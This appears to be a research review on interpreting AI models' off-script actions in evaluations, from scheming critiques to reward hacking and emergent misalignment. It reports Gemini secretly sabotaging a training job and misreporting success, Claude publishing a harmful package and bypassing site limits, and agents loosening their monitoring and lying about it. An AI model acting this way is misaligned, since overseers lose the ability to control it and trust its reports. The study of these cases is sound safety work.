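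Removing the ethical content from the review cut the rate to 35%, and the rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several possible motives together. The recipient also mattered, with Kimi giving the warning in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 23% when it went to a regulator and 11% when it went to a landlord. If ethics had been the only motive, the rate would have varied less, and Kimi would hardly have warned the board so much more often than the regulator. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after other motives were gone, so testing one motive at a time could have missed some of them.

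### The critique in *Lessons from a Chimp*

Some researchers think the original experiments made these misreadings more likely. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers lived with their animals and wrote down the animals' most impressive signs. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimp named Nim and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

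Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see four faults in the research on scheming: much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, nobody has a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and researchers describe results in language that implies beliefs and desires.

One example from Summerfield and colleagues resembles the problem in the three-move game. In a study of models playing chess against a powerful program, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were only unexpected, on the grounds that a model making one intentionally "may be trying to confuse the engine". Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may just have played a bad move. The chess researchers found a reason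 for a surprising move, as forward induction recommends, but did not ask how often the model blunders.

Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that frightening stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It might sometimes recommend one and sometimes the other, and nobody would worry. They argue that a model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down is in the same position. The later finding that clearer instructions remove the resistance to shutdown supports their argument.

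Critics of the blackmail scenario say it closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under heavy pressure, as its designers acknowledged. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves at home. If they are right, an off-script action may reveal only the part the model was playing, and an evaluator's search for a stable type behind it would fail.

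Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that AI systems can't scheme, and say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their objections apply mainly to scenarios that researchers invented. But when Claude broke into real organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests, nobody had written a scenario to tempt it.

Later experiments meet some of their demands. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran their scenarios 20 times per model to estimate frequencies, and made their transcripts public. However, they still searched for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so they warn readers against ranking models by the results.

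### Cases in which the intent was real

In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to train a model in a way that removes some of its internal representations, including those linked to introspection. Gemini has objected twice, and the project lead has restricted where it can post. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Gemini reasons that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it, and writes that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly."

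Gemini then places a file of zeros where the training program will load it instead of the approved data. The job runs for three hours and appears to succeed, but removes nothing. Gemini reports a successful run and admits what it did only when the project lead asks directly.

Gemini intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one run. The other ten models hid none in a combined 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. Those 200 runs are reassuring about the ten models as a group but less so about any one model, because a model that secretly sabotaged 10% of runs would still have a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20.

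In the transcript, Gemini chose a hidden method because it expected an open one to fail, and it left the method out of its report, so neither a slip nor a misunderstanding fits. It is still unclear which payoff state explains the choice. Gemini may have been trying to protect the model in training, or it may have been supplying the plot that the scenario seemed to call for. It mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of the 20 runs, far more often than any model from another company. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to settle the question. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini's suspicion and its sabotage both came from recognising a test.

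Anthropic's September reassessment of its cybersecurity incidents is a stronger case, because the harm was real. In July, the company had accepted Claude's repeated statements that it was inside a simulation. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude got into a security company's database using login details that one of them had leaked.

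Anthropic tested the explanation in three ways:

- It returned Mythos 5 to points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking at much the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands, without the preceding context. They were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.
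- It asked Mythos 5 about the harm afterwards. The model was readier to admit that harm was possible when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Weakening the system's belief that it was in a simulation did little to reduce the attacks, which suggests that this belief was not driving them. Reducing the number of errors, by contrast, had reduced Kimi's shortcuts. The July reading had left out the possibility of a system that values completing its exercise enough to risk real harm. That explanation is worse than the first one, whereas in the shutdown and maths cases the overlooked explanation was more innocent.

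The other models in the incidents behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour was closer to a mistake, although Anthropic still calls it reckless for not checking. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. An evaluator who had taken its one decision to stop as proof of good character would also have been wrong.

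Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents, so the intent it confirmed fell short of scheming.

It also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models attacked only after stating that they were in a simulation. That statement is true in the copy, so the test can't distinguish a sincere belief from a convenient one.

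### The risk of excusing a real case

The investigators who collect harmless explanations also worry about accepting too many of them. A capable misaligned model would probably act where it could plausibly claim to have made a mistake, and after years of exaggerated stories about AI misbehaviour, people may be slow to believe a true one. A collection of cases with innocent explanations also isn't a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that the next case is innocent.

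The same excuses can mislead both people and automated monitors. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour.

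A test that finds no sabotage can also mislead. In UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers placed three Claude models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research, but none did. UK AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success. Similarly, in the three-move game, a system that gains only slightly more by leaving the script than by following it will leave only if it is nearly certain of being allowed to continue, so a tester who never makes it that certain would never see it leave.

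Two of the three models often refused to help with certain safety research tasks, which could look like they were trying to protect future models from control. When Anthropic examined similar refusals, it found that the model may have seen the requests as attempts to trick it into misbehaving. A system that values resisting manipulation would refuse the same requests as one that values its own independence. An investigator could try to tell the two apart by making the request's origin easier to verify, which should reduce refusals only if the system is resisting manipulation.

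Even a good explanation of one run may not apply to the next. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked for the fictional founder of a company that was closing down. It drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, then deleted the line recording the transfer. It never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. In a related run, it recognised that a notice to investors would mislead them and refused to send it. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise the problem, but that doesn't prove it did so in the first run. Whether the first run showed misalignment or a mistake depends on what the system knew at the time.

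### The disclosures of October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of off-script action. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

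At least the last two kinds of action fit a system that puts finishing its task above the limits placed on it. Anthropic came to interpret the worst of the earlier incidents the same way. But the actions would equally fit a system that mistook each deliberate limit for a technical fault to work around. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator could state the limit's purpose plainly and see whether the system still got past it.

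Later that month, OpenAI disclosed two cases involving its own safety controls. According to SecurityWeek, the agents had ordinary programming instructions, which they treated as authority to loosen the monitoring. One of them then answered falsely about what it had done.

A benign reading is that the agents valued completing their work and interpreted their instructions too broadly. This reading leaves out the payoff state in which an agent prefers to work unwatched. The false answer makes that state harder to dismiss because it may be concealment, which the investigators looked for in Kimi and didn't find. The answer isn't conclusive evidence, since models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake.

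The forensic protocol suggests a way to test the two readings. If the agents only wanted to complete their work, they should leave the monitoring alone whenever it doesn't slow them down, and should stop weakening it once the instructions forbid it. If they still weakened it under those conditions, the benign reading would be hard to defend.

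## Do off-script actions follow incentives, and does one predict others?

The investigators in those cases explained one action at a time. An evaluator who reads off-script actions as signs of a system's type also needs to know whether those actions follow a general pattern. A system with stable payoffs should go off script more often when it has more to gain. If an off-script action reveals those payoffs, it should also help the evaluator predict what the system will do in other situations.

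### Varying the incentives

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested whether incentives affect off-script actions. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, the model sorts a chief executive's messages and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it reviews security alerts and can fail to report that an AI system has copied itself elsewhere. They call such actions unsanctioned rather than misaligned, because many have innocent explanations.

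They varied 12 features of these workplaces. Six are strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals.

| Factor | Group | What the researchers varied | Effect on unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Large, usually an increase |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people in the scenario have different aims from the model | Large, usually an increase |
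| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Less consistent |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning | Less consistent |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person will review the model's actions | Weak and inconsistent |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the action would achieve its apparent aim | Small and inconsistent |
| Warning | Non-strategic | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions | Large, usually a decrease |
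| Independence | Non-strategic | Instructions to act alone or to consult people | Large, usually as instructed |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | Advice on how to think about the task | Smaller |
| Filler | Non-strategic | Amount of irrelevant material | Differs by developer |
| Date | Non-strategic | When the scenario takes place | No consistent effect |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | The label around the model's reasoning | Very small |

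For each run, the researchers set the factors at random and independently of one another. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models and fitted an equation of this form:

log-odds of an unsanctioned action = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂.

Here b is the starting level for a given model and workplace, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting. The odds of an action are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

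UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the effect of a goal conflict at an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. That would raise a 10% rate to about 14%, or a 50% rate to 60%. An evaluator could easily miss this effect. She would need about 900 runs with the conflict and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%.

The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict made a clear difference, it increased unsanctioned actions in 92% of those cases. This is hard to explain if off-script actions are only slips.

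Changes in oversight and efficacy had little effect, which is less encouraging for forward induction. A system that reasons like the one in the three-move game should hold back when a reviewer would catch it or when the action would achieve nothing. To test efficacy, one version of a scenario included a calendar showing that the user would meet the email's intended recipient later that day, so failing to send the email couldn't keep the information from that person.

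Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to what stands out in the story than to the consequences of their actions. But they didn't measure whether the models noticed that an action would be futile. The clues to this were often subtle, whereas a goal conflict could fill several paragraphs.

### Why the answer is "roughly half"

To measure how strategic a model's behaviour is, the researchers compared how well different sets of factors predict it. Let A be the improvement in prediction from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and C the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

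(A − B + C) / 2C.

This averages what the strategic factors contribute on their own (A) with what they add once the other factors are in the equation (C − B). For example, if A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%.

The share was slightly above one half overall and between 30% and 70% for most models. Six of the 23 models had too little data to calculate it.

The split depends on which factors the researchers chose. In the example, if they had replaced the date, which hardly matters, with another powerful instruction that raised B to 80 and C to 130, the strategic share would have fallen to 42% with the same models. The split also depends on how strongly they worded each factor and which factors they called strategic, a choice they describe as a judgement call.

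The six strategic factors may also omit an important incentive. OpenAI reports that, during some of their training, o3 and its later models reasoned increasingly about how tasks are graded and overseen. None of the factors varies what a grader will reward, and including one that did might have raised the strategic share.

The share showed no clear trend with capability. More capable models tended to respond more to goal conflicts, with large differences between models, but part of that trend may be harmless. In one workplace, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as unsanctioned. The most capable group included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

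Selection bias affects many studies of rare misconduct. If someone adjusts a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehavior will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the scenario was selected for an unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their scenarios, since they at first saw almost no unsanctioned actions, but they tried out each adjustment on random settings and random models. This makes their comparisons between factors more trustworthy. The scenarios may still not be typical of ordinary use, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, often suspected a test.

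### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Incentives explain only part of the behaviour, and some of the rest may be random. Hägele and colleagues, who found that models' errors become less consistent over long runs, separate the two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the intended one, and variance is how much results differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures follow no pattern.

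They applied the formula to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs of real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models became less consistent over long runs in every setting.

Harder questions might explain this, since they take longer and cause more mistakes, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were less consistent in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't average over attempts once it has deleted a file.

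Critics object that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a very capable model whose few errors are random counts as incoherent. So does a player that randomises because that is its best strategy. They also say that the paper's abstract overemphasised cases where larger models were less consistent, when in most of the experiments size made no difference or improved consistency.

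The comparison of short and long attempts is also open to the objection that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern might then come from the questions and be no evidence about the models.

Members of the team accepted that the word "incoherence" had confused readers and that their blog post had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues uses "incoherence", which the current paper replaces with "error-incoherence". In the revised blog post, they say that the relationship between intelligence and consistency is inconsistent, and call the link between consistency and longer tasks the most robust finding. In reply to the critics, one member argued that a model is safer if its copies have different wrong goals than if they all share one. The same researcher said that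 a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome.

That last claim fails for a schemer that acts rarely. Suppose a system should do a task honestly, which scores 1, but fakes a fraction f of its attempts, which score 0. Its total error is f, its squared bias is f² and its variance is f(1 − f), so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 1 − f. This is 10% for a system that fakes 90% of attempts, but 99% for one that deliberately fakes 1% of them. The measure therefore can't distinguish a rare slip from a rare deliberate choice, which is the distinction an evaluator needs.

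### A newer test of consistency

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a perfectly coherent system can also give varying answers, either because the question is ambiguous or the system is indifferent between the answers. For example, when the AI system in the three-move game is certain of being allowed to continue, it is indifferent between following the script and taking the gain, so it might do one the first time and the other the next, even with the same payoffs.

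To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times. A second model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. If the 20 answers split evenly between two positions, the model effectively holds both.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's Fable, held an average of 1.06 positions per question, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues add that most conventional measures of consistency, applied to the raw data of Hägele and colleagues, show the opposite of the trend Hägele's team reported for larger models.

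These results make a stable type more plausible for current models but don't establish one. The test is designed to catch only glaring contradictions. It also uses single questions, while Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long reasoning and long series of actions, where agents' off-script actions usually happen.

### From one setting to another

A system that responds to incentives and answers consistently can still behave very differently across situations. In the runs Järviniemi and colleagues collected, GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in 5,309 runs across ten workplaces. In an eleventh, where it had to compile a review, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 30% of 2,248 runs. The researchers think confusion about the task explains some of these failures.

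Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89% of runs in one email scenario and in none of 1,448 runs in another. An evaluator who had seen the model in only one of these scenarios could have badly misjudged how it would act in the other. This difference is far larger than the effect of a goal conflict.

Even within a run, one off-script step need not lead to another. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what models do when researchers write part of their record for them. It reports that GPT-5.2 avoided continuing a misaligned course of action about 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.5 openly pointed out the earlier misconduct most often, about 48% of the time, while most models did so less than 10% of the time. However, a model that declines to continue misconduct written by someone else might still continue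 its own.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

The best evidence that one kind of action can signal a broader disposition comes from experiments on reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, training that rewards a system for its results. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to fool the automatic tests on programming tasks later sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, in situations unrelated to the cheating. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

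Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test runs. Its misconduct in other tests clearly increased in training runs where it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models. In one experiment, the models first learned about three cheats from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts. Two Olmo models then learned to cheat reliably. The researchers trained each model twice, with the same method but different random seeds. The table gives the share of misaligned responses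 in later tests.

| Model and training run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Blackmail to block a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

In the last test, the model assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can then invent a violation. Knowing only that a model had learned to cheat was reason to worry that it would do this, but the rates in the other tests were not similar. Even the two training runs of the same model differed widely. The result for Olmo 7B is also less certain than it looks, because a version trained without any chance to cheat had drifted slightly towards misalignment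 too.

Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had only memorised three tricks, and that a wider range of cheats might cause more general misconduct. A later experiment counts against this. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a much more varied set of coding tasks, without first giving them documents that described the cheats. Both models came to cheat frequently and often tried to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet their misconduct on the tests from the Anthropic study stayed close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. In this experiment, cheating predicted more cheating, mostly on similar tasks, but little other misconduct.

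In all these experiments, the researchers rewarded cheating thousands of times, so they know that the training changed the model. But an evaluator who sees a single cheat doesn't know whether training rewarded cheating or the cheat had a local cause, such as an impossible task.

### What the system took to be permitted

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when they added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

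Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect with lines such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models cheated, but in other tests behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment occurs when a model generalises from doing bad things to being a bad model. If cheating is allowed, the model has no reason to make that generalisation.

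Two systems can use the same trick on the same test and have very different dispositions. If both use it almost every time, the evaluator can't tell from the trick which of them she is facing. She would need to know how the cheating was presented to each system in training.

Asking the system may not help. Jose and Stastny also tried to convey permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while theirs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

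Jose and Stastny think that the documents changed what the model said about cheating without removing an older association between cheating and bad character. In another experiment, they used documents to teach the model a new association, between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning, and this one did carry over into its behaviour. They tested only one model, with four or five training runs per condition, but the difference between the groups was as clear as it could be with so few runs.

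Other results on permission are mixed. In two of their tests, Golechha and colleagues saw the most misconduct under inoculation prompts, but they acknowledge that the rates were too low to support much of a conclusion. The researchers who trained Kimi and GPT-OSS tried the reverse, telling the models during training that cheating was a clear sign of misalignment. The models learned to cheat anyway, and their other behaviour hardly changed. Permission therefore seems to matter most in models that already associate cheating with bad character. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that particular contexts can still trigger misconduct after common remedies appear to have worked.

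Broad misconduct isn't always evidence of a single bad character either. Graham and colleagues tested one version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on examples of reward hacking, and another trained to write insecure code. These two contradicted themselves more than any other models in the study. Asked 20 times who it was, the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible kinds of answer, while the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position. Both retrained models were also much worse at basic maths, so general damage may explain some of the contradictions. An evaluator who saw either model write insecure code or cheat would be right to expect more misconduct, but she couldn't infer that a stable set of payoffs was driving it.
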